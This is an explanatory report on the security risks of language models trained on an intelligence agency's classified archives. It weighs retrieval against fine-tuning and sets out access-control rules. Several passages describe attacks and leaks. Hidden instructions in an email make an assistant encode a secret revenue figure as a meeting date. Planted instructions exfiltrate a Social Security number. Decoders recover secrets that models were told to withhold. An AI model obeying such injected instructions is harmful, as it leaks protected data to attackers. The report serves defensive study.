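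The thief can also question the model without being watched. The agency couldn't log the questions, limit their number or cut the thief off, and the thief could remove any refusals with further fine-tuning. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, found that someone who steals a model needs only computing power and the model's architecture to run it, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The example agency started from an open model, so the architecture is public. RAND put the cost of running a leading model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, so a million answers of 500 tokens each would cost less than $2,500.

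Language models have made stolen files much easier to exploit. A person who spent five minutes on each of a million reports would need about 42 years of full-time work, and the Snowden committee thought even Snowden probably did not know the full contents of what he had taken. At RAND's price, a language model could read all 1.25 billion tokens in the agency's archive for about $6,250. The thief could also build a search index from the reports or fine-tune the same open model on them. Someone who steals the files can therefore reproduce the model, or something close to it, but can't recover most of the files by stealing only the model.

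An agency can't recall a stolen model or a stolen document, but the damage from a stolen model would be harder to assess. After Snowden's leak, the Defense Department reviewed all 1.5 million documents, and the committee expected the government to spend billions of dollars on limiting the harm. If someone stole the agency's model, the agency could list the reports used to train it, but not the ones the thief would manage to extract. A thief who keeps the weights may also be able to extract more in five years than today, as extraction methods improve.

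### What the thief still lacks

A leaker who wants the public to believe a story needs authentic documents. When a supervisor doubted that a video Manning had leaked was genuine, Manning sent her links to the official copy and the published one so she could compare them. Manning also prepared a disc of the video for the news agency Reuters and put a classification sticker on it to make it look authentic. An answer from a stolen model has no original to compare it with, so the agency could say that the model had made it up, which would often be true.

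A foreign intelligence service can do more with an unproven answer, because it can investigate it. It can choose which answers to investigate by comparing the stolen model with the public base model, as researchers do when they measure memorisation. If the stolen model gives a name a much higher probability than the base model does after words such as "the source is", that suggests the agency's reports contained something about that person. It isn't proof, because fine-tuning also changes probabilities for other reasons, such as the style of the reports or the countries they cover.

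Even a poor test can be useful to such a service. Suppose ten of a ministry's 10,000 officials secretly work for the agency, and the service tests every name. If the test flags eight of the ten and 1% of everyone else, the shortlist will have about 108 names. Only about 7% of them are sources, but the service can watch 108 people far more easily than 10,000. The other hundred or so are innocent and may suffer for being on the list.

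For a thief who can reach it, the assembled training set is a better target than the model. The set is complete and exact, its reports show where they came from, and it takes up one twenty-eighth as much space as the weights. However, the agency can delete the set or move it offline after training, while the weights have to stay on a running server for as long as staff use the model. Deleting the set means finding every copy, including backups and the tokenised version that the training software reads, which anyone with the tokeniser's vocabulary can turn back into text.

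Advice written for AI companies can lead an agency to overlook this. RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are so expensive to produce. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND gave training data less attention because companies often collect it from public sources or buy it. The agency's base model is free to download, but its training data is secret, so it should protect the assembled data at least as strictly as the weights.

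Analysts have to open reports to do their jobs, but they can use the model without opening the weights file, because the software that runs the model reads the file and returns only answers. This makes the weights easier to guard. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can keep on secured servers, with technical know-how, which is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An archive with thousands of readers is hard to secure for some of the same reasons as know-how. The agency might therefore be able to guard its model better than its files, but it still has to guard the files, so the model is an additional target.

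### Spies, insiders and ordinary users

An outside spy has the most to gain from stealing the weights. The spy has to break in, so reaching ten compartments through one server is much less risky than breaking into each separately. The spy's employer also has time to query the model offline and has other sources for checking its answers. It would still prefer the training set or a search index, but if the agency has deleted the training set and never built an index, the model is the best single target left.

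The model's value to an insider depends on what they can already access. An administrator who can open every store has little reason to take the weights, because the original files are smaller and better. Someone approved for one compartment would learn more from the model, but probably can't copy it. The engineers who maintain the model are a new risk. The inspector general in the Teixeira case said that computer specialists need access to a system but not to the intelligence on it. That distinction is hard to keep for weights, because an engineer who can copy the file in usable form can also run it and ask it questions, so the agency may have given that engineer access to ten compartments without noticing.

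Like Bob with the pay policies, an ordinary user approved for compartment A may get an answer that draws on compartment H. Stronger protection of the weights doesn't prevent this, because the user doesn't have to break in. But the agency can block that user's account, which it can't do to a thief who runs the model offline.

### Leaked weights and other kinds of model theft

The known leaks of weights began with people who had permission to hold a copy. By 2024, RAND knew of one clear case and one debatable case of a leading model leaking beyond recall. The first was LLaMA, a 65-billion-parameter model that Meta offered to approved researchers in February 2023. Within days the full model was on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Two members of the U.S. Senate (2023) complained to Meta that anyone in the world could have it "without monitoring or oversight". Strangers shared LLaMA even though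 it takes up 130 GB at 16 bits per parameter, almost as much as the example agency's model.

In the second case, a model from the French company Mistral leaked in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. The agency can learn little from either case about the secrets it might lose, because LLaMA's training data was reportedly public and the concern over both leaks was about the models' abilities.

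As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report of outside hackers stealing a leading AI company's weights. This is weak evidence that it has not happened, since a spy agency that copied a model would keep quiet and the victim might never notice. There also seems to be no public case of anyone stealing a model trained on a government's or company's secret files, so estimates of what a thief would learn from one rely on experiments that extract training data from other models.

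Reports of stolen AI are often about something other than weights. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally released 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026). Source code can help an attacker or a competitor, but it doesn't contain what a model learned in training.

Other attackers use a model without copying it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. These attackers want free computing power, but a spy who hijacked the agency's model in the same way could question it about all ten compartments until someone noticed, without having to move 140 GB.

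Competitors can also imitate a model through distillation, in which they send it large numbers of questions and train their own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory about distillation by Chinese companies. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and said they had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

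Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Lawfare. That is about 670 per account, which a busy customer might also reach. Imitators who train a new model on the answers don't receive the weights, and their model can learn a secret only if the answers reveal it, directly or in combination. Outsiders would also struggle to open thousands of accounts on a classified network. If the agency had 5,000 users, 16 million questions would mean 3,200 from each. But a spy looking for one name needs far fewer questions than someone copying a model's general abilities, and might need only a few dozen from a single working account.

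## Choosing between training on the data and looking it up

Instead of training on its reports, the agency could leave a publicly downloadable base model unchanged and give it the relevant reports each time somebody asks a question. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or retrieval for short. The secrets stay in the files, where the access control lists still work, and a thief who copied the weights would learn nothing about the agency. But the agency gives up whatever a model can learn only by training on the archive.

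### How retrieval answers a question

Software first builds an index. It cuts each report into passages, say five of 250 tokens each, and a small model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning. Passages on similar subjects get similar embeddings. The index stores each embedding with its passage, and should also store the passage's label and access list. The example agency's index would have 5 million entries.

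German describes an analyst who asks such a system for the latest count of US warships in the Persian Gulf. The system checks which reports the analyst may read, turns the question into an embedding q, and compares it with the embedding d of each permitted passage:

similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The score is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and usually much lower when the subjects differ. The system pastes the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, into the prompt (the text that the model receives) along with the question. The model reads these roughly 2,500 tokens and writes an answer, ideally citing the report behind each statement. Its weights don't change. When the session ends, the system deletes the question, passages and answer from the model's working memory.

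The University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis* reports that computer scientist James Purtilo worried in 2024 about secrets spilling from one intelligence project to another because models learn from their prompts. Secrets can spill this way only if the operator saves the prompts and trains on them, or carries notes from old sessions into new ones. An agency that runs the model on its own servers can switch both off, but it still has to keep a log for investigators, and the log needs the labels of everything quoted in it.

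The system must check permissions before the model reads anything. If it searches only documents the analyst may open, no text from compartment H gets into the prompt. The weights don't contain that text either, so no wording of the question can extract it.

The system could instead search everything and discard the forbidden passages before the model sees them. This protects the text equally well but is inefficient. If the relevant passages are spread evenly over ten compartments and an analyst is approved for only one, the system has to fetch, on average, about ten times as many passages as the prompt needs. A badly designed interface might also show that some results were removed, and the analyst would then know that another compartment has something on the subject. Checking only the finished answer is much worse, because filters miss paraphrases of forbidden text.

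Retrieval also makes labeling easier. The trained model's answers have to carry the label of the whole archive, while a retrieved answer takes its label from ten passages that the system can list. If they all come from compartments A and B, the answer needs only those two compartments on its label, and the list can serve as the list of sources that Obama's order requires.

### What training adds

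Retrieval gives a model facts, but the model may not be able to use them. It might misread a report full of the agency's abbreviations, although a glossary in the prompt would help. Some skills are difficult to put into a prompt. A model usually needs to train on many examples to recognise a new type of radar in satellite images, in any season and from any angle.

Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft compared fine-tuning and retrieval in 2023 on multiple-choice questions about events more recent than the models' training data. Mistral 7B, a small open model, answered 48% correctly on its own. Fine-tuning on text about the events raised this to 50%, and fine-tuning on several paraphrases of the text raised it to 59%. With retrieval alone, the model answered 88% correctly.

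Training did better in a 2024 study of farming questions by Balaguer and colleagues, also at Microsoft. Fine-tuning raised accuracy by more than 6 percentage points, and retrieval added another 5. In one experiment, the fine-tuned model used what it had learned about some regions to answer questions about others. The models in both studies are several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones. Still, the studies suggest that retrieval is the better way to supply particular facts and that adding training can further improve accuracy.

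The best reason to train a model on the data is to learn patterns across very large numbers of records. A search of medical records can find one patient's admissions, but ten retrieved charts won't show how a rare combination of illnesses usually develops. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained Foresight, a model that predicts patients' future health, on about 10 billion events such as diagnoses, hospital visits and vaccinations. The records, with names removed, covered about 57 million people, and the training took place inside NHS England's secure data environment.

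NHS England paused its Foresight AI model in mid-2025. Bodies representing family doctors had objected that practices shared the patient records for Covid-19 research, and said they hadn't been told about the AI training. Removing names and securing the servers didn't address this objection, which was about what the data was used for. A retrieval system can check the purpose of each request, whereas training uses the records before anyone knows what users will ask the model.

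For text, retrieval can now do some of what once required training. A model working as an agent can run a search, read the results and search again, so it isn't limited to ten passages. For one important question, it could read the entire archive for the $6,250 estimated earlier, or a single compartment for $625. An analyst approved for all five compartments that contain flying times from the unnamed airstrip could ask an agent to collect them and work out the location. The analyst would have to think of asking, though, and a trained model may pick up the pattern unprompted.

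### The Pentagon's plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing whether to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* calls this the first known sign that makers of language models might train on such data. Surveillance reports and battlefield assessments could become part of the weights. Language models were already used on classified networks, for example to help analyse targets in Iran, but they only read secret material and were not trained on it.

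Under the plan, a copy of the company's model would be trained in a data centre accredited for classified work. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The official said the Pentagon would first test how well the models performed with unclassified data, such as commercial satellite images.

That trial could show whether training makes the models more useful. Commercial satellite images don't need to be kept secret from colleagues, so the trial would show little about leaks unless the testers also planted invented secrets in the data and tried to extract them.

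According to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*, Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, thought the main danger was inside the military. If the whole department used the same model, people could get information from it that their clearance doesn't cover. Mehta thought the information was unlikely to become public, since the trained versions would be for military use only. An accredited data centre does little about the risk within the department.

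As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public report that this training has begun. In the spring, the War Department, as the Pentagon now calls itself, announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the approval covers Impact Level 6 networks, which are for secret data, and a semi-official Level 7. A model can run on such a network and answer questions about secret files without being trained on them.

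Later news is also about the use of models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that about 90% of the military's classified work with Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers. Vincent also mentions "government-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, the department's internal chatbot platform. The term suggests training on government data, but when ChatGPT joined the platform at the end of August, it was for unclassified work, according to Tucker (2026), in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*.

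The public record would probably not reveal a secret training run, however. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit, many of them heavily redacted. Smaller projects may also have gone ahead without much notice. AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, has described specialised models on isolated government networks whose knowledge is limited to data their operators selected. This suggests that some government labs already train models on their own material, though it doesn't indicate the scale.

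US intelligence agencies also face a legal obstacle to training. In November 2024 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on AI under Executive Order 12333, which governs intelligence activities. Buying a commercial model does not count as collecting its training data. But an agency that fine-tunes a model on data covered by the order has to follow the traditional rules on keeping and querying that data, according to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026). The paper points out that the framework assumes information comes in separate units that people can tag, query and delete. This is true of passages in an index but not of a model's weights.

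### Where retrieval fails

Much of the public argument for retrieval comes from companies that sell it. Nicolas Chaillan, who founded the AI platform Ask Sage, told German that the government market was probably worth $2 billion. Ask Sage had subscriptions from 14,000 teams in 27 agencies, and another company bought it for $250 million. Raymond's company, Unstructured, converts messy files into a form that a search index can use. The suppliers are right that a model can't reveal a file it has never been given. They have less reason to discuss their product's weaknesses, most of which are in the permissions and the index.

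A retrieval system protects documents only as well as the access lists it checks. Most organisations have files that too many people can open, and these do little harm while nobody knows where to look. If 0.1% of the agency's reports have access lists that include too many people, that is 1,000 reports, and an assistant that searches by meaning will find them for anyone on those lists who asks about the right subject.

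Labels can be wrong too. An error rate of 1% in the 49 million derivative classification decisions of 2017 would have produced 490,000 wrong labels. *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that the Pentagon is starting a pilot in which AI manages classification. A memo about the pilot blames outdated procedures for "dysfunction". Better labels would make retrieval safer, but if the software puts a report in the wrong compartment, the permission check will give the wrong people access to it.

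Permissions also go out of date. Many systems copy the access lists into the index and refresh them on a schedule. If the refresh runs at midnight, an analyst who loses access to compartment B at nine in the morning can keep retrieving its reports for fifteen hours. The system can avoid this delay by checking permissions in the original store before adding each passage to the prompt, but this makes it slower.

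A single index over everything puts all the data in one place again, which the agency wanted to avoid, and is more valuable to a thief than the trained model. The agency can instead keep ten indexes, one inside each compartment, and have the system query only those the analyst is allowed to use. The retrieval software should sign in with the analyst's own credentials. If it uses an account that can open every index and filters the results itself, one mistake in its code or one intruder on its server can expose all ten compartments.

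If an agency keeps the text in the compartments and pools only the embeddings, the embeddings still need the same label as the text they came from, because much of that text can be recovered from them. An embedding of 1,024 numbers, at two bytes each, takes up 16,384 bits, about sixteen times what a compressed passage of 1,000 characters needs. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell trained a model to turn embeddings back into text, and in its best setting it reproduced 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Longer passages were much harder to reproduce word for word, but the model also recovered patients' full names from the embeddings of clinical notes, and a name may be all that a spy wants.

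Where the model runs also matters. Breaking Defense's *How to tame your chatbot* (2024) described products with a front end in a secure government cloud that quietly sent users' questions to a commercial model outside it. Retrieval sends several pages of secret text to the model with each question.

Adding retrieval to a model that has already trained on secrets doesn't restore the permissions. AFCEA says that in the specialised government models, "the AI isn't allowed to answer from memory" and must find and cite documents first. This is a sensible defence against invented answers, but a model can still cite a permitted report while adding a detail it learned from a forbidden one.

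### Models that give away what they were told to hide

An agency may want to take a shortcut by giving the model everything relevant and telling it not to mention whatever the user isn't cleared for. In 2026, two groups of researchers tested how well models keep a secret in their prompt.

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven models a secret word, such as "violin", "justice" or "invoice", and told them not to mention or hint at it. Each model then wrote a short story. A guesser, normally the same model in a new session, saw two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

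The secret word never appeared in a story, but the guesser was right 64% to 79% of the time for five of the seven models. When the secret word was "lighthouse", Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man climbing a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. The guesser named the word in 45 of 210 trials when it saw a single story and had up to twenty attempts.

Stricter instructions changed the form of the leak. When models were told to avoid every theme and image associated with the word, they wrote stories so unrelated to it that the guesser usually chose the wrong story. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the guesser was right only 9% of the time, so anyone who reversed its answers would have been right 91% of the time. The stricter instructions did stop the guesser from naming the word outright in all but 2 of 210 trials.

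Leakage rose with model size. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed none, while the guesser was right 84% of the time with the 70-billion-parameter version, which is as large as the agency's model. Leakage was also higher when the secret was in the user's message instead of the operator's standing instructions, and some retrieval systems put their passages in the user's message. Short jokes showed no leakage, and only one of five models leaked clearly in five-paragraph essays. An intelligence assessment is more like an essay than a story, so the effect in ordinary office work may be small. The test also used one prominent word, and a fact buried in ten pages of retrieved text might influence the writing less.

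In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) recovered exact secret numbers from language models. They gave eight commercial models a secret number and an instruction never to reveal it. All eight refused every one of 160 direct requests. The researchers then gave the models harmless, unrelated tasks and trained a small model, the decoder, to guess the secret from the answers. They used 1,000 secrets for each model and each length of number, and set aside a tenth of the data to score the decoder.

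In the best settings, the decoder recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. It recovered 82% of the four-digit numbers from Opus and 44% from Gemini, where a random guess would be right once in 10,000 tries. It did worse on eight-digit numbers, getting at most 41% of the individual digits right, compared with 10% by chance. The decoder recovered nothing measurable from two of the eight models, GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast, at four digits or more.

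Fairoze and colleagues think the models leak because they avoid writing the value they are protecting. If a model with a secret 7 writes 7 less often than usual, a reader with enough samples can notice the gap. The decoder got about 5% of Opus's digits right when Opus was given a one-line rule, and 64% when it was given a long confidentiality policy. An agency that responds to a leak by writing a longer and more emphatic policy could therefore make the leak worse.

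The attack depends on conditions that real secrets would often not meet. The attacker needs to know how long the number is, and the instructions have to single out the protected item. When the instructions only asked for discretion in general, the decoder recovered nothing. Ordinary personal facts were also harder to infer than digits. In a test on made-up users' health and finances, a trained reader detected 14% of the facts at a false-alarm rate of 2.4%, compared with 8% for a model that only looked for hints in the text.

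Attackers who can influence what the model reads do much better. Fairoze and colleagues planted instructions that made a personal assistant encode a nine-digit Social Security number in a prearranged feature of its output. With Opus, they recovered the first digit in 97.1% of trials and the other eight in 76.5% of those, or the whole number about 74% of the time. Retrieval systems are exposed to this kind of attack because they paste documents written by other people into the model's prompt, and an intelligence archive contains plenty of text from adversaries.

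Neither experiment showed a way for a user to reach a file that the system never fetched. The results are a reason to limit what a person can learn by controlling what goes into the prompt, and not to rely on instructions that tell the model to withhold information.

### Everyone who will see the answer

The usual permission check covers the person who typed the question, but other people may read the answer. An assistant might reply in a group chat, add a paragraph to a shared document or send an email. Bhatt and colleagues argue that everything a model uses should be authorised for every participant in the exchange. If P is the set of people who will see the answer and A(d) is the set of people allowed to read document d, the system may use the document only when

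P ⊆ A(d)

Suppose one analyst is approved for compartments A to D and another for C to F. When they question the assistant together, it may search only C and D. Larger groups have fewer compartments in common. If each person has an even chance of being approved for any one of ten compartments, two people share 2.5 compartments on average and four people share fewer than one. Users will find this frustrating, and someone will suggest using the most senior person's permissions for everybody. That would let the others see material they aren't approved to see.

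The rule must also cover earlier parts of a conversation. An analyst might discuss compartment A with the assistant and then invite a colleague who isn't approved for that compartment. The passages from A are still in the prompt, even if the screen hides them from the newcomer. The system should either start a new session or remove everything the newcomer isn't allowed to read, including the model's summaries of it. Notes that the assistant keeps between sessions need the same check each time it uses them.

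### Criteria for choosing

An organisation should start with retrieval if its users mostly want facts from documents, especially if the facts change often, people need to see the source, or somebody may later demand deletion. Retrieval is also the better choice whenever users have different permissions. The organisation could instead train a separate adapter (a small attachment to the model) for each compartment, or restrict a trained model to people approved for everything in its training data, but both options lose part of the benefit of combining the data.

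Training is worth considering for a skill that takes thousands of examples to learn, such as reading radar images, or for patterns that no search would find. The organisation should then ask whether less sensitive data would teach the same skill. A model can learn to write in the agency's style from reports that every employee may read, and can look up the names of sources when an authorised person needs them. If the aim is to find connections between compartments, a small team approved for all of them can use retrieval, with agents that read a very wide range of documents, before anyone builds a model for the whole workforce.

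A trial can settle much of this before any training. The agency could put 500 real questions to a retrieval system and sort the failures by cause. Suppose 100 answers are poor. In 60 cases the search missed the right report, in 25 the user had no permission to read it, and in 15 the model had the right passages but misunderstood them. Better search would fix the 60. In the 25, the access rules worked as intended, and training could improve those answers only by breaking the rules. The case for training therefore rests on the other 15 questions, 3% of the total, and a glossary might fix some of those.

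## Deciding who may use a model trained on restricted data

Bhatt and colleagues propose that a person may use a fine-tuned model only if they have permission to read every document in its training data. Lacking permission for one report among a million would exclude them. Under this rule, an agency that already knows who should have the model may train it only on documents that all of those people have permission to read.

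This prevents leaks because the base model learned only from public data, so any secret in the weights came from the fine-tuning documents, which every permitted user can already read. The agency doesn't need to know how much the model memorised or whether it quotes or paraphrases, and future improvements in extraction methods won't change the result.

The rule excludes some people unnecessarily, because the weights may hold nothing from the one document a person can't read. But no current test can prove that, so the rule applies as if the weights held information from every training document. In a group conversation, every participant must be allowed to use the model. If anyone isn't, the assistant has to switch to a public model.

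### Why filters and data cleaning are not enough

Bhatt and colleagues reject giving everyone the model and blocking the bad answers, though many organisations would prefer this. They argue that filters catch leaks only some of the time and that a leak may not look like a secret. In their example, Bob emails Alice to suggest a meeting. The email contains hidden instructions for Alice's assistant to look up Project X's revenue in millions and propose that day of the month. The revenue is $7 million, so the assistant drafts a reply suggesting 7 May. Alice sees a harmless date and sends the reply. This assistant looked the figure up, but a model that had learned it in training could leak it the same way.

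Even a good filter lets many restricted answers through when many people use the model. Suppose 5,000 staff ask 20 questions a day each, and 1% of the 100,000 answers contain something the person asking isn't allowed to read. A filter that catches 99% of those still misses ten a day. Someone who wants a particular secret can also keep rephrasing the question until an answer gets past the filter.

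Software can remove duplicates, names and card numbers from the data before training, but a pay policy or a business strategy has no fixed pattern to search for, and it may be exactly what the model is supposed to learn. Training methods that discourage memorisation would have to be so strong that authorised users would also get a poor model. Bhatt and colleagues also reject differential privacy, which limits the effect of any one item on the model, partly because a company's secrets often appear in many related documents.

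### Choosing documents and users together

If the agency trained on everything, the rule might leave nobody to use the model, so the agency has to choose the documents and the users together. Bhatt and colleagues treat the access lists as a graph. Documents are on one side, people or groups are on the other, and a line joins each document to everyone who may read it. A safe choice is a biclique, which is a set of documents and a set of people where every document is joined to every person.

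Take four documents and four people. D1 is open to A, B, C and D, D2 to A, B and C, D3 to A and B, and D4 to C and D. The main options are:

| Training documents | Permitted users | Permissions covered |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | A, B, C, D | 4 |
| D1, D2 | A, B, C | 6 |
| D1, D2, D3 | A, B | 6 |
| D1, D4 | C, D | 4 |
| D1, D2, D4 | C | 3 |
| All four | nobody | 0 |

The last column multiplies the number of documents by the number of users. Two options tie at six. Leaving out D3 lets C use the model, while including it gives A and B a model trained on three documents instead of two. To choose between them, the organisation can give important documents or users extra weight. If D3 counts double, the three-document model scores 4 × 2 = 8, against 6 for the other.

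If an administrator already knows who needs the model, software can find the documents quickly, in one pass through the archive. It keeps every document whose access list includes all of those people. For A and C, it would keep D1 and D2.

The search is much harder when the administrator has no group in mind and wants the largest biclique. With four people there are only 15 possible groups of users. With 300 people there are about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast on every large case. Bhatt and colleagues therefore use a shortcut:

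1. Take one of the access lists in the archive as a trial group of users.
2. Collect every document that the whole group can read.
3. Add anyone else who can read all of those documents.
4. Discard the result if it has too few users or documents. Otherwise, multiply the two numbers.
5. Repeat for every different access list and keep the highest score.

On the four documents above, the scores are 4, 6, 6 and 4, so the shortcut finds both of the best options. But it can miss the best option in other cases. Suppose one document is open to A, B and C, and another to A, B and D. The shortcut tests only those two lists, and each scores 3. Training on both documents for A and B would score 4, but the shortcut never tests that option because no document's list is just A and B.

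The method is certain to find the best answer only if the best group of users exactly matches some document's access list. Bhatt and colleagues expect this to be common in companies, where a few groups usually control access to very many files. The running time depends mainly on the number of different lists times the number of documents. A million reports with 2,000 different lists would need about 2 billion comparisons, which one server can manage. If every report had its own list, the method would need 500 times as many.

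The example agency may not need the shortcut. If its access lists simply follow its ten compartments, a computer can check all 1,023 combinations of compartments.

### The rule in a commercial product

Microsoft has used this method in Copilot Tuning, a service for fine-tuning models on a company's own files. Microsoft offered it to customers with more than 5,000 Copilot licences (Chandra, 2025, *Introducing Microsoft 365 Copilot Tuning*). The consultancy Ernst & Young and the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault had tried the service first.

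The person making a model selects files and names the security groups that should have access to it. According to Microsoft, the software then leaves out any file those groups can't read and suggests other groups that would let it use more of the data. Only members of the chosen groups can use the finished model.

File permissions can change after training, but the model doesn't change with them. According to Microsoft's administrators' guide, the service copies the selected files, with their access lists as they stood at the time of tuning, and doesn't update the copy automatically. The retention and data-loss rules for the original files don't cover the copy. The model's owner can change who has access to the model at any time, and should repeat the check against the training files before adding anyone. Microsoft advises customers to "treat each model as a copy of the trained data", sound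 advice for the example agency too.

An organisation can keep enforcing the rule by storing the list of training documents with the model and checking every night who may still read all of them. But the group of users will tend to shrink. If one file in 100,000 has its access list narrowed each week, a model trained on 100,000 files will lose some of its users about once a week. To let them back in, the organisation has to retrain the model without that file. Microsoft says customers of Copilot Tuning must also retrain when someone whose data is in the training set makes a valid request for deletion under European privacy law.

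itelio's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a repost of a notice to customers, reports that Microsoft is moving Copilot Tuning to another of its products, Copilot Studio. New tuning would stop by 20 August 2026 during the move, but existing tuned models would keep working. Microsoft planned a preview of the new version from September and a general release from December.

### Labelling a model trained on secrets

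For classified reports, the all-documents rule gives much the same result as the existing rules on labels. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020) quotes the National Archives' definition of derivative classification, which includes "generating in new form information that is already classified". Weights that retain anything from a classified report seem to fit this definition. If so, the Bell-LaPadula formula for combining labels applies to the model as it would to a written summary. Adding one Top Secret report from compartment C to 200,000 Secret reports from compartments A and B would make the whole model Top Secret, with all three compartments on its label.

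Users must have the right approvals and also need the information for their work. Somebody approved for all ten compartments may have no reason to read most of the million reports. Managers can judge requests for separate files as they come, but before giving someone the model they have to decide that the person's job requires the whole archive, which is probably true of very few jobs.

Aggregation can make even the combined label too low. Suppose the flying times from the unnamed airstrip are all Secret but its location is Top Secret. The formula labels the model Secret, and anyone approved for all five compartments passes the all-documents rule, yet they might learn the location from the model. Bhatt and colleagues assume in their proof that people who may read every document may also know whatever the documents imply together. This is reasonable in most companies but can be wrong in intelligence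 work. Before the agency sets the label, an official with the authority to classify information should have people or AI agents question the model to look for such combinations, and should raise the label if any are found.

As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public US guidance on marking a model trained on classified data, though agencies may have secret instructions. The notice that ISOO issued on 30 March is mostly about what staff may enter into AI systems. It forbids them to enter classified information into any system connected to the internet or to a network without the right accreditation. It also describes "open" systems, which may keep learning from their users, and "closed" ones, which stay the same until developers change them, but it gives no instructions for marking the weights of either. ISOO lists no other notice about AI up to 4 November.

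Other official documents help a little:

- The rules that ODNI's *Common Intelligence Community Interim Guidance* applies to fine-tuning on collected data also apply when an agency only connects a model to that data, and they cover sharing it as well as keeping and searching it.
- In May 2025, the NSA, the FBI and others joined in publishing CISA's *AI Data Security*. It recommends giving an AI system's inputs and outputs the same classification, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSA Issues Cybersecurity Guidance and Best Practices for AI Systems* (2025), a law firm's summary. The advice covers sensitive data in general. If training data counts as an input, every answer should carry the label of the training data.
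- For documents that keep changing, ISOO's *Guidance on Executive Order 13526* tells staff to mark the portions they can, and not to use a portion they can't mark as a source for a new classified document. Nobody can mark portions of a model's weights. If the same principle applied to models, an analyst could not cite the model as a source and would have to trace each statement back to a report.

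Until better guidance appears, the agency can put the combined label on the weights file, keep the list of training reports with it, and require analysts to find the original report before they use the model's answer in their work.

### Whether the rule makes models useless

The obvious objection is that a model under this rule will have too few users or too little data. Suppose each of the agency's 5,000 staff has an even chance of being approved for any one compartment. The number who could use a model trained on k compartments is then

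users = 5,000 / 2ᵏ

About 2,500 people could use a model trained on one compartment, 625 could use a model trained on three, and five could use the model trained on all ten.

Real approvals are less random, because people who work on the same subject usually need the same compartments. If 400 people on the Middle East desk all have access to the same three compartments, the agency can give all of them a model trained on 300,000 reports from those compartments. The rule works well for such teams, but badly when the model is meant to combine data that the agency deliberately keeps apart.

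*DOMBA* (2024), a paper on access control for language models, argues that emails from a single department may not be enough to teach a model to write good emails for the organisation. This concern is weaker now because current models write competent emails without any company data. *SudoLM* (2024) objects that separate versions for different users are a burden to train and maintain, which is still true. If the agency has eight models and withdraws a report that four of them trained on, it has to retrain those four.

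Even the ten-compartment model might be useful to the five people allowed to use it, because it could point them to connections in a million reports that they would never have time to find themselves. But the agency would be paying to train the model and guard 140 gigabytes of secret weights for five users, when retrieval might serve them just as well.

Several researchers have tried to serve all users with one model instead. SudoLM is trained to reveal restricted knowledge only when the prompt includes a secret key. In *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) steer a model's internal signals, as it answers, towards what the user may know. One sign of demand for such methods is the US Air Force's AI strategy, which gives priority to automated security across several classification levels so that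 troops keep access to critical information, according to Collins (2026) in *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield*.

These methods could make a shared model safer, but everyone can still query a model that can draw on restricted information. The agency then depends on the model behaving as intended for every possible question, and no test can cover them all.

Relaxing the rule slightly has the same problem. If a person needed permission for only 99% of the million reports, they could use a model trained on 10,000 reports they may not read. If 1% of those were extractable, that would be 100 reports, possibly from the compartment that disclosure would harm most. An agency might reasonably accept that risk for an important purpose, but it would have to base the decision on tests of that model. A named official should consult the managers of the affected compartments and take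 responsibility for the decision. The strict rule should be the default because it doesn't depend on such tests.

### When the labels are wrong

Like retrieval, the strict rule depends on correct access lists and labels. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that lists can be wrong and leave the problem for later work. If a label is too strict, the software leaves the document out and the model learns a little less, but a label that is too loose lets the document into a model for people who shouldn't see it.

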